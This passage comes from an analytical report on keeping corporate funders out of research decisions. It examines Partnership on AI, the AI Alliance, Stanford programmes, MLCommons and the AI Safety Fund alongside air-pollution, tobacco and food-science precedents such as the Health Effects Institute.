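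The Partnership treats these payments as unrestricted gifts, so a company can't use its fee to order a particular study, such as one on AI in hiring. The company can still decline to pay the next year, and leaving is easier because it has no unfinished project to abandon. The founding companies began with multi-year grants, whereas a yearly contribution lets each partner reconsider every year. Business provided 53% of the Partnership's revenue in 2025. If ten companies had paid equal parts of that, losing one would cut total revenue by about 5%, and losing six would cut it by nearly a third.

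The rule also has two gaps. It applies only to "primary" corporate funding, so a company can make a further gift for a stated purpose, as Microsoft did in 2024. It also applies only to companies. In *Our Funding*, the Partnership lists a separate category of project money, for which funders "collaborate with PAI on a specific project with explicit outputs and outcomes". The outcome might be harmless, such as ten newsrooms adopting a guide, but this arrangement lets a foundation with firm views about AI help design a project, which a company can't do by paying its ordinary fee.

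The bylaws require the board to have equal numbers of directors from companies and nonprofit organisations. It began with six of each, and the Partnership later set out a plan to grow to 18 in *Updated bylaws expand size and grow diversity of voices on Board*. If 18 directors decide by simple majority, a proposal needs ten votes, so neither the nine company directors nor the nine nonprofit directors can pass one alone, but either group can block one.

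Company and nonprofit directors have the same power to block a framework, but their vetoes can affect research differently. Suppose a draft covers AI at work, labels for synthetic images, and tests of the partner companies' own agents. Company directors who dislike the tests can reject the draft until the staff remove them. This lets the directors influence the research without dictating any findings, and the staff may learn to leave such tests out of the first draft. The nonprofit directors can reject the shorter version, but then no research gets approved, and a company that didn't want its agent tested loses little.

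Still, the company directors probably don't vote as a bloc. The bylaw change opened their seats to firms other than the founders. In 2026 the BBC's director of research and development replaced Apple's director of AI research as chair of the Partnership on AI board. One vice-chair comes from the bank Capital One and the other from the AI Equity Lab. A bank that buys AI systems might welcome tests that a company selling them would rather avoid. Companies could in theory fill the nonprofit seats with friendly people, so it also matters who picks those directors. At the time of the bylaw change, the head of the ACLU of Massachusetts chaired the nominations committee.

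Under the last rule, directors approve the overall framework but do not decide the substance or outcome of any project, even when the work goes against the founding companies' profit interests. For example, a director who disliked a draft on AI and layoffs would have no authority to change its conclusion.

But the rule restricts only directors, and other people from partner companies also contribute to the research. Google supplied a case study for the Partnership's framework on synthetic media, and a Salesforce executive works with its steering committee on AI in business. These contributions may improve the work, and the staff can reject them. The published rules also do not mention the Partnership's fundraisers, who have the most immediate reason to worry about annoying a funder.

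The Partnership still treats such ties as relevant despite the firewall. In the *Funding Disclosure* for one study, it stated that it had paid for the work itself, that Apple contributes to its general budget, and that an Apple employee sat on its board when the study came out.

### Bail software and facial recognition

Two disputes give some idea of the positions the Partnership takes when its members disagree. The first began in November 2018, when California was replacing cash bail with a system that relied more on risk scores, which are computer estimates of how likely a defendant is to miss court or commit a crime. The Partnership's staff asked academic members to contribute to a joint statement to the state's Judicial Council.

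The MIT Media Lab was a member of the Partnership. In The Intercept's *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019), a former researcher at the lab recalled concluding with several colleagues that courts should not use the scores at all. They objected that the draft presented bias as a technical fault that better data could fix. Joichi Ito, the lab's director, complained in private that the Partnership would "water down stuff we try to say".

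The final statement focused on minimum requirements for using the software responsibly. It also noted that many experts thought no one should be detained on a score alone, without an individual hearing. The researcher considered this a meek concession, and an easy one because none of the major companies in the Partnership sold such software. The account is partisan, since the researcher had volunteered with a prison-abolition group that opposed the scores. VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020) says the Partnership had opposed the use of algorithms in pretrial risk assessment, which makes the statement sound much firmer.

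One of the Media Lab researchers also wrote that no nonprofit had any power in the Partnership. Formally, that was wrong, because nonprofit directors had held half the board seats since 2017. But it may have been a fair description of commenting on a draft, because a partner may have no director on the board, and one that only comments has no vote on the result.

The second dispute ended when Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, resigned on 13 October 2020 after about a year as a partner. In its resignation letter, Access Now said it had found "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" in the Partnership. It did not think that the Partnership had changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society regularly. It also said that the partners' views differed so radically that the Partnership's publications were of little use to an organisation that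 wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other technologies that enable mass surveillance.

Terah Lyons, then the Partnership's executive director, replied through VentureBeat that changing industry practice takes a long time, and that the Partnership had run programmes for only two years. She said some companies had already made incremental changes because of the Partnership. Her examples included Facebook and Microsoft taking part in a contest to detect deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings. She declined to name the companies involved in other work. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership decides case by case where it can have the most impact, and is not always in the best position to take a side. It had instead published an educational resource on the technology.

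Access Now didn't accuse any company of changing a finding, so its resignation is no evidence that the firewall failed. It is more troubling that, across the two disputes, the Partnership criticised, at least mildly, a technology that its largest members did not sell, but took no position on facial recognition, which Amazon and Microsoft sold. We would expect this if the staff avoided offending the companies that pay, but also if the Partnership spoke only where its partners roughly agreed. Three partners, the ACLU, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, had led or supported bans on facial recognition, so there was no agreement to report.

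Two cases aren't enough to show which explanation is right. But the difference matters less in an organisation that works by consensus, because any large group of partners can prevent a strong position by disagreeing with it, whether or not the group pays. Separating fees from research doesn't remove that power. Publishing dissents would at least make it visible, and so would naming the partners who contributed to each position. VentureBeat reported that the Partnership rarely named them.

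### The SAIGE Council

On 29 October 2025, Partnership on AI announced the SAIGE Council, a standing body of researchers and other experts to advise it from outside. Partnership on AI says the Council is meant to ensure that the organisation's work meets the highest standards of independence and rigour. Seven of the thirteen members work at universities. Others came from Microsoft, OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, though the Partnership now lists the OpenAI member as having left that company.

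The Council's job is to advise. Its mandate in *SAIGE Council* is to identify important questions, recommend actions, advise on the Partnership's new strategic plan and help develop a public roadmap. Neither the announcement nor the mandate gives it the power to stop a project, delay a report or publish a view that the Partnership rejects. The chief executive chairs the Council, so the person most likely to receive its criticism also runs its meetings.

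The Partnership on AI had set up the SAIGE Fund the previous December with a gift from Microsoft, in honour of Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer and the Partnership's founding board chair (Partnership on AI, 2024). The fund was to support an advisory body that would inform the Partnership's "agenda-setting and impact". The rule on "primary" funding allows further corporate gifts such as this one. A Microsoft researcher sits on the resulting Council, and another Microsoft executive, Natasha Crampton, was a director of the Partnership when it accepted the gift.

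This doesn't show that Microsoft controls the Council's advice. Thirteen experts with reputations of their own would be hard to control, and most of them have no job at stake. The Council could also make it harder to drop an awkward subject quietly. If the public roadmap recommends tests of AI agents and the strategic plan contains none, outsiders can ask why. But the Council and the Partnership are developing the roadmap together, so they may settle disagreements before outsiders hear of them. A right to publish a dissent would give the Council some independence even without a veto.

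### The case for having members in the room

People who defend the membership model see company involvement as valuable in itself, apart from the money. When Microsoft made its gift, Crampton argued that wider use of AI requires expertise from industry, academia and nonprofits to guide its governance and build trust in it. Paula Goldman, who is in charge of ethical and humane use at Salesforce, argues similarly in Partnership on AI's annual report that organisations can guide AI's responsible development by comparing their experience of using it in business.

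One argument for involving companies is that they know how their systems fail in daily use, and outsiders often don't. For example, 18 organisations submitted case studies of how they had applied the synthetic media framework, and the Partnership drew its practical lessons from them. Academics working alone would have had to guess at much of this information.

The other part is that companies are more likely to adopt guidance they helped to write, and guidance protects people only if companies follow it. Lyons made essentially this argument in her reply to Access Now. A rights group can demand a ban from outside, but someone also has to persuade product teams to change what they do next month.

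Companies' expertise is a good reason to consult them, but it doesn't justify the vote on the research framework that the membership model gives them. An engineer can explain how a product fails, share data and point out errors in a draft without her employer having that vote.

Adoption is a better reason to give companies a vote, since people tend to feel bound by what they have approved. The evidence that it works is thin here. Taking part in a contest to detect deepfakes doesn't show that a company has changed its products, and Access Now, which had watched from inside for a year, saw no change in the companies' attitudes. Membership suits writing guidance much better than testing members' products. If a nonprofit is writing guidance on labelling synthetic images, it makes sense to weaken a clause so that six companies will follow it. But if it is measuring how often an agent hides its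 mistakes, the companies' agreement has no bearing on the result.

### Two legal entities, research themes and shared benchmarks

The AI Alliance, a coalition for open AI development, separates membership fees from research by using two legal entities. It announced in June 2025 that it had incorporated as a charity and a business association (AI Alliance, 2025). The charity is for research and education, while the association is for advocacy and industry standards and is the only one that charges dues.

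On paper, the AI Alliance separates fees from research more strongly than the Partnership does. Companies' dues pay for its policy, advocacy and industry programmes, and a university can join the research side without depending on a fee-paying member's goodwill. Members in the top dues-paying tier get a seat on a policy steering committee, and those in the next tier get a vote for that committee. Any influence companies buy this way should therefore be over lobbying, which is better than influence over research.

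The charity and the association share leaders and staff, however. The AI Alliance's *Leadership* lists Anthony Annunziata of IBM as chair of the charity's board and a member of the association's. One person runs marketing for both bodies, and another runs finance and operations, including membership payments and donations. The two also share fundraising targets, including more than $100 million for open data, models and agents. Raising money together makes it difficult to keep fundraisers away from the research.

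The boards of the AI Alliance generally stay out of day-to-day project decisions, as the Partnership's directors do. But the boards or their delegates must approve most projects that join or leave the programme, and a single steering committee oversees strategy for both entities. An earlier list of AI Alliance dues shows how fees could influence research. For $75,000 a year, an invited "anchor member" got a seat on the programme's steering committee and could review and comment on research early. Large companies paying $50,000 got early access but no stated right to comment. The descriptions of the newer tiers no longer mention early comment.

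The charity expects members to contribute in kind instead of paying dues, and these contributions can also involve a company more directly in the research than a payment would. For example, an engineer on loan from a member firm may choose the test data.

The Stanford Center for AI Safety, a university research centre, sells companies a closer relationship with its researchers. The top tier of its *Industry Affiliates Program* costs $300,000 a year and includes engagement with two research themes and support for named research or a named scholar. The tier below includes engagement with one theme. A member can also send a visiting scholar for another $75,000. "Engagement" could range from hearing about results to suggesting experiments, and suggesting experiments would give a member much more influence over the research.

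Earlier terms were more explicit. Companies paying $300,000 could "help define the research agenda", take part in the leadership of the Stanford Center for AI Safety, and sit on its board of advisors. The current wording suggests a move away from direct influence over the agenda, though practice may not have changed. The earlier terms did favour independence in one way, because the centre expected these companies to stay for at least three years. A company that has committed $900,000 over three years has less leverage in the first two years than one that decides each year whether to renew.

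University policy provides some protection. Stanford University's *Establishment of Industrial Affiliates and Related Membership-Supported Programs* treats membership fees as unrestricted support and requires such programmes to preserve academic independence and to publish and share their results broadly. The AI safety centre says it releases all its research and software openly and shares member-funded results with both members and the public. A member that dislikes a finding therefore can't keep it private, which is an advantage over confidential consulting.

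Stanford has allowed paying members quite different degrees of involvement in research decisions. *Inside the program that partners Stanford labs with private companies*, in The Stanford Daily, reports that members paying $250,000 a year to the university's Natural Gas Initiative got a permanent seat on a governance board that helped set research priorities and recommended projects for seed funding. The Stanford AI Lab's *AI Affiliates Program* is stricter. A member that gives extra money may ask for it to support a listed research area or a particular professor's work, but the programme's director decides how to spend it. This separation works only if the director can refuse a request without fear of losing the company's payment the next year.

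Separating fees from research decisions is harder for MLCommons, a consortium that builds benchmarks, or standard tests for AI systems, because its paying members help build safety benchmarks that grade their own products. A benchmark is partly an agreed standard, and companies are more likely to use one they helped build. But it also measures their products, so they have a stake in the results. Keeping directors out of individual projects wouldn't help much, because the conflict of interest comes from members helping to build the test.

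Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 dangerous requests, and the best-known models answer between 20 and 40 of them when they should refuse. If the pass mark is 5%, every model passes, but at 3% some fail. Rivalry between companies gives some protection, since none wants a test that favors a competitor and each has engineers who can spot one. But it doesn't protect against a test that is too easy for everyone, because all the companies gain if every product passes.

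A benchmark organisation can reduce this risk by dividing the work. Members could suggest kinds of harm to test for and point out badly worded questions, while people with no product in the test choose the final questions, keep them secret and set the pass mark before anyone sees a score. This would use members' knowledge without letting them grade their own products. It would cost more, because someone other than the members would have to do the skilled work.

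Rebecca Weiss, executive director of MLCommons, which produces safety benchmarks, also sits on the board of the charity of the AI Alliance, a coalition for open AI. Such overlaps are common in a small field and may do no harm, but they mean that organisations with separate rules can be run by some of the same people.

### A member who only helps to hire

A firewall that keeps members out of individual research projects can still leave them with influence over what gets studied. Suppose Ana represents a member firm on a nonprofit's board. She has never asked to see a draft or commented on a study, but she sits on the five-person committee that hires the chief executive. One of the two finalists wants to spend a third of the budget testing agents that member firms sell. The other would spend that money on advice for companies that buy the agents. Ana votes for the second candidate, who wins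 by three votes to two.

Ana took no part in any decision about a project, so the firewall held in a narrow sense. But her vote changed more research than most interference with drafts could. If the budget is $9 million a year and the new chief executive stays for five years, her vote decided how $15 million is spent. A firewall is meant to stop a payer's wishes from affecting what researchers study, so a rule that permits this vote is too narrow.

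Ana may have had good reasons for her vote. Perhaps the second candidate was the better manager, or the first had a poor plan for the tests. Nobody could tell her motive from the minutes, and Ana might not be sure of it herself. A rule against voting for self-interested reasons would therefore be useless, because only a rule about who may vote can be enforced.

A company director's influence also continues after the appointment, because the new chief executive knows who hired them and who can fire them. At Partnership on AI, the board uses market data to set the top manager's salary and reviews it every year. This is ordinary good practice for a charity, and the equal split of seats prevents the company directors from deciding alone. But they still help set the pay of the person who oversees the research, and the rule about projects doesn't cover this. The Partnership's conflict-of-interest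 policy requires directors and senior staff to disclose a financial interest to those considering a "transaction or arrangement". The policy plainly applies when the board considers a contract with a director's employer, but it is less clear whether it applies when a director prefers a candidate who would avoid research on her employer's product.

One could object that whoever hires the chief executive will have interests. Directors from campaign groups may prefer a candidate who expects disaster, and academics may prefer one who would fund academics. If only a few insiders choose, the organisation may drift with nobody to correct it. A company director may also be the best judge of whether a candidate understands the technology.

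These are good reasons to let Ana interview the finalists and give the committee her opinion, but not to give her a vote. Campaigners and academics have biases too, but they don't control the organisation's income. The Health Effects Institute, an air-pollution research body partly funded by carmakers, goes further by choosing directors who don't come from its sponsors.

An organisation that can't persuade its members to give up so much could still limit the damage by reserving most places on the hiring committee for people whose employers don't pay fees. It could also give the chief executive a fixed term and let the board end it early only if most of the nonprofit directors agree. On a board of 18 with nine nonprofit directors, at least five of them would have to agree. Ana could still help choose who runs the research, but her firm and its allies could not remove that person for publishing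 something they disliked.

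## Tests of separation in air-pollution and tobacco research

Few AI nonprofits have had funding rules for long enough to show whether the rules work, but research on air pollution, tobacco and food has a longer record. Three organisations in those fields took money from companies for science that bore on the companies' products. The Health Effects Institute (HEI) has not let vehicle makers choose or review its studies since it began in 1980. The Center for Indoor Air Research, which three American tobacco companies created in 1988, let scientists choose some projects and tobacco executives choose others. The International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI), which food companies finance, presents itself as an objective scientific body. Researchers have read some of its correspondence with academics.

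### Two payers who distrusted each other

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) grew out of a conflict between vehicle companies and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). From 1977, the Clean Air Act required the companies to test the health effects of their emissions. In *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (2022), Dan Greenbaum, then HEI's president, describes the result as "dueling, defensive science" that did not advance understanding. The head of the EPA and the companies' chief executives looked for an alternative, and HEI opened in 1980. By 2000, HEI typically received half its money from the EPA and half from 28 companies that made or sold vehicles and engines.

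A carmaker would prefer studies to find that exhaust does little harm, while a regulator that has just limited exhaust would prefer them to find that the limit saves lives. Neither would keep funding studies it thought the other controlled, so both had a reason to accept rules that kept them both out of the research.

The EPA's administrator and the main industry sponsors must agree to HEI's directors, so each side can object to someone it considers hostile. No director may be affiliated with a sponsor, which rules out employees of either side. At Partnership on AI, by contrast, half the directors come from companies. HEI's chair in 2025 was Richard Meserve, a lawyer who once led the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and most of the other directors came from universities and medicine. The board appoints HEI's scientific committees without asking the sponsors.

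Sponsors have the most say at the beginning of the process and almost none later, according to the Health Effects Institute's *Strategic Research Plan 2025–2030* (2025) and its *Conflict of Interest Policies*:

| Stage | Who decides | What sponsors may do |
|---|---|---|
| Research priorities | Research committee | Suggest topics |
| Call for proposals | Research committee | Comment on the draft |
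| Choice of studies | Research committee, with the board's approval | Nothing |
| Oversight | Research committee and staff | Lend an expert for a site visit, in some cases |
| Review of results | Separate review committee | Nothing for ordinary reports; lend an outside reviewer for some special reports |
| Renewal of funding, every five years | Each sponsor | Decide alone |

Outside experts first score the applications. The research committee then judges the best of them on scientific merit, how well they answer the call, and whether they fit with HEI's other studies. It also follows the funded work. Because this gives its members a reason to want the study to look like a good choice, a second, independent committee reviews the results.

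Researchers have to write a full report of every analysis they ran, so they can't publish only the ones that worked. The review committee sends the report to outside reviewers, asks for changes, and writes a commentary on the study's strengths and weaknesses, which HEI publishes alongside the report. Outside auditors also check any study that involves human subjects or is likely to matter to regulators.

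The Health Effects Institute says it publishes all results, whether positive or negative, but its review committee has occasionally decided not to publish a report, according to its *Final Report and Review Process*. Scientists, not sponsors, make that decision, and the researchers remain free to publish in journals.

The exception for special reports is more worrying. These are HEI's large reviews of the evidence on a subject, and regulators are especially likely to use them. The exception lets a sponsor's employee with "unique expertise" serve as an outside reviewer. The reviewer can only comment, but would still see a draft that matters a great deal to the employer.

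In the year to June 2025, HEI spent $4.8 million on studies and another $1.5 million, or about 32 cents per dollar of research, on planning, selecting, managing and reviewing them. Any funder would have some of these costs, so separation accounts for only part of the $1.5 million.

### The reanalysis of two studies of fine particles

HEI's best-known work began with a dispute over other researchers' data. The Harvard Six Cities Study had followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted, after allowing for other risks such as smoking. A much larger study, which used American Cancer Society data on 552,138 adults, found a difference of 17%. Both linked the higher death rates to fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across and come mostly from burning fuel.

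In 1997 the EPA used these studies to support new national limits on fine particles. Some people in Congress and industry questioned the results and demanded the data, but the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality. Harvard and the American Cancer Society asked HEI to arrange an independent reanalysis and agreed to give the team HEI chose access to their data.

HEI placed several groups between its sponsors and the findings. Its board appointed an expert panel, which chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa through a competition. An advisory board that included interested parties suggested questions early on. A separate panel, drawn from the review committee, then examined the team's findings. Neither the EPA nor the private sponsors reviewed the text before publication.

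The team audited a sample of the original records and found a few errors, none of which made a material difference. It then repeated the calculations. The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) gives a relative risk of death of 1.28 for the Six Cities Study, against the original 1.26, and 1.18 for the Cancer Society study, against the original 1.17. (A relative risk of 1.28 means a death rate 28% higher.)

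Next, the team tested whether the link would hold up under other analyses. Adding factors that the original papers had left out, such as marital status and lung function, barely changed the results. But when the team allowed for the fall in pollution during the Six Cities Study, the association with deaths dropped substantially, though it remained statistically significant. In the Cancer Society data, the association also shrank when the team allowed for similarities between neighbouring cities, and again when it added sulphur dioxide, another pollutant from burning fuel. The team concluded that more than one pollutant might be responsible for the deaths.

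HEI published this result even though it was bad for industry, but that is a weaker test of the firewall than it first appears. According to Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates*, the findings were costly to the operators of fossil-fuel power plants, who were not the companies that shared HEI's core funding with the EPA. The EPA had based its new limits on the two studies and presumably hoped they would hold up. A suspicious carmaker could have said that HEI had sided with the regulator. I think the report is fairly good evidence against that, because a team trying to please the EPA would have had little reason to draw attention to sulphur dioxide.

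HEI's 2010 review of research on traffic pollution is a more direct test, since it examined pollution from the products its sponsors sell. The review found strong evidence that traffic pollution makes children's asthma worse, and suggestive evidence that it causes several other health problems. A second review, in 2022, covered more than 350 studies and strengthened the case that traffic pollution harms health. BMW, Ford, General Motors, Toyota and Volkswagen were still listed as sponsors in 2025, so the unwelcome findings did not drive them away. They may have had other reasons to stay, including their legal duties to test emissions and a wish to influence what HEI studies next.

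The reanalysis did not end the argument over particles. In 2017 James Enstrom published a paper that challenged established work on air pollution and deaths. Inside Climate News reported that the American Cancer Society said it could not confirm that the data were authentic, and that scientists whose work the paper had criticised published a detailed rebuttal, but that the first Trump administration was receptive to Enstrom's views. A firewall can make a finding more credible to undecided readers, though opponents may still reject it.

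### Criticisms of HEI, and its money in 2025 and 2026

The most useful early criticism of HEI concerned the relevance of its research. The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed HEI when it had completed four projects and had 49 under way. GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986) reports that officials from both the EPA and industry considered the work credible and objective. The EPA rated at least 44% of the research as highly relevant to current policy, so up to 56% may not have received that rating. GAO suggested that HEI and the EPA talk more openly so that they could agree on more projects.

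That advice shows a real drawback of keeping sponsors at a distance, because researchers may answer questions that no decision-maker has asked. To address this, HEI now consults sponsors widely on its five-year plans. This probably makes the work more useful, but it also lets sponsors try to steer HEI away from an awkward subject before any study exists. Sponsors then use the plan to decide whether to renew their funding, so HEI has a reason to write one they like.

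A later criticism concerned accounting rather than bias. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Reported Outlays Under EPA Grant R828112-01* (2005) questioned about $2.0 million of the costs HEI reported under an $18.75 million agreement, because the institute had not kept adequate records. For example, staff timesheets did not list the EPA grant as an option for charging time.

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) now faces a difficulty because its two main funders no longer contribute roughly equally to its core work. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2025) shows that EPA grants for air-pollution research fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million in the year to June 2025, while industry contributions stayed at about $5.3 million. The EPA's share of the combined amount fell from 45% to 30%. These shares are approximate because the industry figure may include some money from oil and gas companies for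 a separate energy programme. The EPA also paid $5.1 million for energy research, more than twice as much as the year before, and still supplied 56% of HEI's total revenue.

The institute lost $2.5 million that year, leaving it with $5.9 million in net assets. Donors had restricted the use of all but $2.1 million of that, which was enough for about seven weeks of spending.

In September 2025 the EPA's air office gave HEI a new grant of $15 million over five years, according to federal award data on HigherGov. That averages $3 million a year. If industry keeps paying what it did in 2025, the EPA will supply about 36% of HEI's core funding rather than half.

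In January 2026 Congress passed a budget without the deepest cuts proposed for the EPA. The Trump administration had proposed reducing the agency's budget by 55%, the House of Representatives by 23% and the Senate by 5%, according to Inside Climate News' *EPA Funding Salvaged in US Congress Spending Bill*.

A change in the EPA's goals may matter more than a change in how much it pays. CMM's *2026 EPA Budget Avoids Drastic Cuts* (2026) describes the agency's head as pursuing the "biggest deregulatory action in U.S. history", which aims to remove 31 environmental and health protections. The award data list three official goals for HEI's new grant: clean air, land and water; American energy dominance; and the protection of car-industry jobs. A regulator with the last two goals may welcome evidence that exhaust rules do little good as much as a carmaker would, and HEI would then have two funders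 who want the same answer.

HEI's publications so far show no sign that a less adversarial EPA has affected its research. A study it released in February 2025 found that national tailpipe rules had probably helped to reduce problems such as low birth weight and early birth, while local measures against congestion had made little difference. But HEI chose that study years earlier. Any effect would show up first in the subjects HEI chooses between now and 2030.

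### Two ways to get money from tobacco companies

The Center for Indoor Air Research said its mission was to fund high-quality, objective research on indoor air, including second-hand smoke. The tobacco companies behind it needed to defend smoking in public places. According to a European Environment Agency history of the industry's tactics, its main motive in this area was to create controversy about the risks of its products. Its tactics included funding research that supported its position and criticising research that did not.

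The Center funded some projects through ordinary applications, which a group of other scientists reviewed. Tobacco executives awarded money to others directly, through what the Center called "special review". *Industry-Funded Research and Conflict-of-Interest* (Barnes and Bero, 1996) compared the two groups of projects.

The projects that executives approved through special review were more likely than the peer-reviewed ones to be about second-hand smoke and to support the industry's position. The industry was also more likely to use them to argue against limits on smoking in public places. Barnes and Bero suggested that the companies were using special review to produce data for legislatures and courts. They thought the peer-reviewed projects might have helped the industry by giving the Center credibility and good publicity and by drawing attention to other indoor pollutants.

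This is close to a natural experiment, in which circumstances rather than a researcher create the groups being compared. Most comparisons of funded with unfunded research involve different payers. Here both groups had the same payers, organisation and general field, and differed mainly in who picked the projects. If tobacco money alone had determined the results, they should have been similar in both groups.

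However, nobody assigned projects to the two routes at random, and the executives' projects also differed in subject from the scientists'. Suppose, with invented numbers, that executives picked 20 projects, 16 of them on second-hand smoke, and scientists picked 80, 20 of them on second-hand smoke. Suppose also that half of each group's smoke studies supported the industry and none of the other studies did. Then 8 of the executives' 20 projects (40%) would support the industry, compared with 10 of the scientists' 80 (12.5%). The executives' projects would be more than three times as likely to support the industry, but only because a larger share of them were on second-hand smoke.

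A better comparison would cover only the smoke studies, ideally with judges who didn't know which route each study had come through. Even then, a gap could come from a selection effect, as with the heart researchers, rather than from slanted results.

The difference in subject is also a finding. Executives who could choose freely chose the question on which they most needed help. The scientists who reviewed the other applications may have been entirely independent in judging quality, but the tobacco companies had set the programme's scope. If the companies wanted the public to think about mould and carpet fumes, a fair competition for the best research on those subjects served their interests.

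A more recent tobacco case shows how a funder can set the scope of research by contract. Philip Morris International funded the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World under a 2018 agreement that made the money conditional on research into "tobacco harm reduction", or replacing cigarettes with products meant to be less dangerous. The agreement described the foundation as "free from influence" by the company. *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* compared this version with a 2020 revision and found that the phrase had become "free from improper influence". The revision also said that nothing in that section stopped the foundation from exchanging information with the company. These changes don't prove that the company interfered in any study, but the new wording requires someone to decide which influence is improper, a distinction the original didn't make.

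### The International Life Sciences Institute

ILSI works on nutrition and food safety and takes money from food companies. On paper, it shares one of HEI's protections, since it says that it does science and does not lobby. *Are industry-funded charities promoting "advocacy-led studies" or "evidence-based science"?* (Steele, Ruskin and colleagues, 2019) examines whether ILSI's conduct matches that description.

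Many American academics work for public universities, which must release documents on request. Between 2015 and 2018 the campaign group U.S. Right to Know filed five requests covering correspondence with researchers at four universities. Steele, Ruskin and Stuckler (2020), in *Pushing partnerships*, searched the 15,078 pages the group received for cases in which the International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI) had promoted industry positions. They concluded that corporate funding had led to industry influence over some of ILSI's activities, and that ILSI had tried to use the credibility of academics to support its funders' views.

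Gary Ruskin, one of the researchers, works for the group that filed the requests, which campaigns against food-industry influence. The e-mails are public, so anyone who doubts the interpretation can check it. The more serious limit is that a search for examples of influence can show that it happened but not how often. If 50 of the 15,078 pages were damning, readers would still not know whether ILSI behaved well the rest of the time.

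ILSI also worked on rules for handling industry funding, which it receives itself. *Beyond nutrition and physical activity*, a study of ILSI's work on scientific integrity, conflicts of interest and public-private partnerships, concluded that this work weakened independent efforts on those subjects. In a separate review of such principles, 14 of the 54 documents had industry links. A nonprofit seeking a model conflict-of-interest policy could therefore adopt one that companies with a conflict of interest helped to write.

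### What the better record had in common

HEI has the best record of the three. Unlike the others, it had a co-funder whose interests opposed those of the companies, had its studies chosen by people outside the companies, and had to publish the results. It also refuses to take policy positions, but this probably doesn't explain its record, because ILSI made a similar promise.

Having funders with opposing interests helps protect a research organisation's independence. Before a study, each funder can object to directors who favour the other. Afterwards, the organisation can survive if one funder leaves in anger. The Health Effects Institute would have lost about 40% of its 2025 revenue if every industry contributor had stopped paying, which would have done serious damage but might not have forced it to close. The Center for Indoor Air Research also had several funders, but they all sold cigarettes,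 so they would probably have objected to the same findings.

Outside selection stops payers from picking the researchers most likely to please them, but the tobacco case suggests that it works only within the subjects the payers allow. HEI's research committee sets the final priorities and chooses the studies, so it has more control over the questions than a panel that only scores applications.

A duty to publish prevents funders from suppressing results they dislike, but it does not help with studies that nobody commissioned. These cases give less evidence for this condition than for any of the others, because HEI had the other protections as well.

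We can't tell from three cases which of these conditions matters. An organisation can have or lack each of the three, which makes eight combinations, and these organisations cover at most four, even if we count the Center's two routes separately. HEI met all three conditions, so its record would look the same if two of them were useless.

The funders' interests could also explain both the rules and the results. HEI's founders wanted to end a dispute, and people who want that will write strict rules and also tolerate unfavourable findings. The tobacco companies wanted material for a defence. Carmakers could also fit cleaner engines, while tobacco companies, like the asbestos makers, had no such remedy. Strict rules might have failed at the Center because its funders could not accept honest answers, and loose rules might have done little harm at HEI.

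The evidence about the organisations also differs in kind. HEI's good reputation rests largely on its published reports, its own account of its rules, and a government review from its first decade. Steele and colleagues judged ILSI by e-mails that its staff did not expect outsiders to read. Most organisations would look worse if judged by such e-mails, and HEI might too.

Part of this objection doesn't apply to the comparison inside the Center for Indoor Air Research, because the founders' motives and the product were the same for both kinds of project. I would therefore trust outside selection more than either of the other two conditions, despite the difference in subjects. The case for an opposed co-funder rests mostly on reasoning about incentives, though HEI may now supply some evidence if its rules stay the same while the EPA's aims move closer to the carmakers'. An experiment in India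 that changed who chose and paid pollution auditors is much better evidence of cause than any of these histories.

AI nonprofits could copy two of HEI's protections fairly easily. A board can hand the choice of studies to outsiders and promise to publish every result, if its members will accept that. Finding a co-funder with opposing interests is harder. A foundation worried about catastrophe might offset the influence of AI companies' money when the question is whether a model is dangerous. On other questions the two may agree, since both could prefer research on future systems to research on harms from products already on sale. A government agency could fill the EPA's role as long as its aims differ from the companies'.

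## Pooling the money and letting someone else choose the researchers

A pooled fund collects money from several payers and decides which researchers receive it. Unlike a firewall, which limits what a payer can do inside an organisation it has already chosen to support, a pool takes away the payer's choice of whom to support. Suppose six AI companies each spend $2 million a year on outside safety tests. If each company hires its own evaluator, a company that dislikes a report can hire a different evaluator the next year, and the critical evaluator loses that company's whole fee. If all six pay into a pool, the pool can hire the critical evaluator again, and the unhappy company can only complain or stop contributing.

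The Health Effects Institute is a pooled fund, since carmakers and a regulator pay for its core research and its own committees pick the studies. Its record suggests that pools can work. A pool also deals directly with the selection effect, because a company that can't pick researchers can't favour those whose methods suit it. But whoever runs the pool gains that power, so the choice of who runs it matters a great deal. The funders still decide how much to give, and usually what subjects the money is for.

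### The AI Safety Fund under an outside administrator

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with four philanthropic donors: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Together they committed more than $10 million. Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) lists the donors but not how much each contributed, so an outsider can't tell how much of the money came from the companies and how much from the philanthropic donors.

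The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit consultancy founded in 1997, ran the fund through a body called Meridian Prime. The institute had worked on subjects such as climate, food systems and public health, and it sold no AI. But the fund was never fully separate from the companies. Meridian said it would work "in partnership" with their association, the Frontier Model Forum, and draw on its members' expertise. An advisory board with a range of perspectives was to guide the fund's priorities, and the Forum was to announce the board's members.

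The first grants came in April 2024 and went to "solicited grantees", according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. This means the fund approached researchers instead of holding an open competition. That is a quick way to start, but it gives whoever draws up the list a lot of influence, and the announcement did not name those people.

The fund also paid only for research on versions of AI models that companies had already deployed. This was practical, since outsiders can seldom get access to any others. But if a company used a powerful model internally for six months before releasing it, the fund could not have paid anyone to study it during those months. Such a rule sets the scope of the research, as the tobacco companies did at their research centre.

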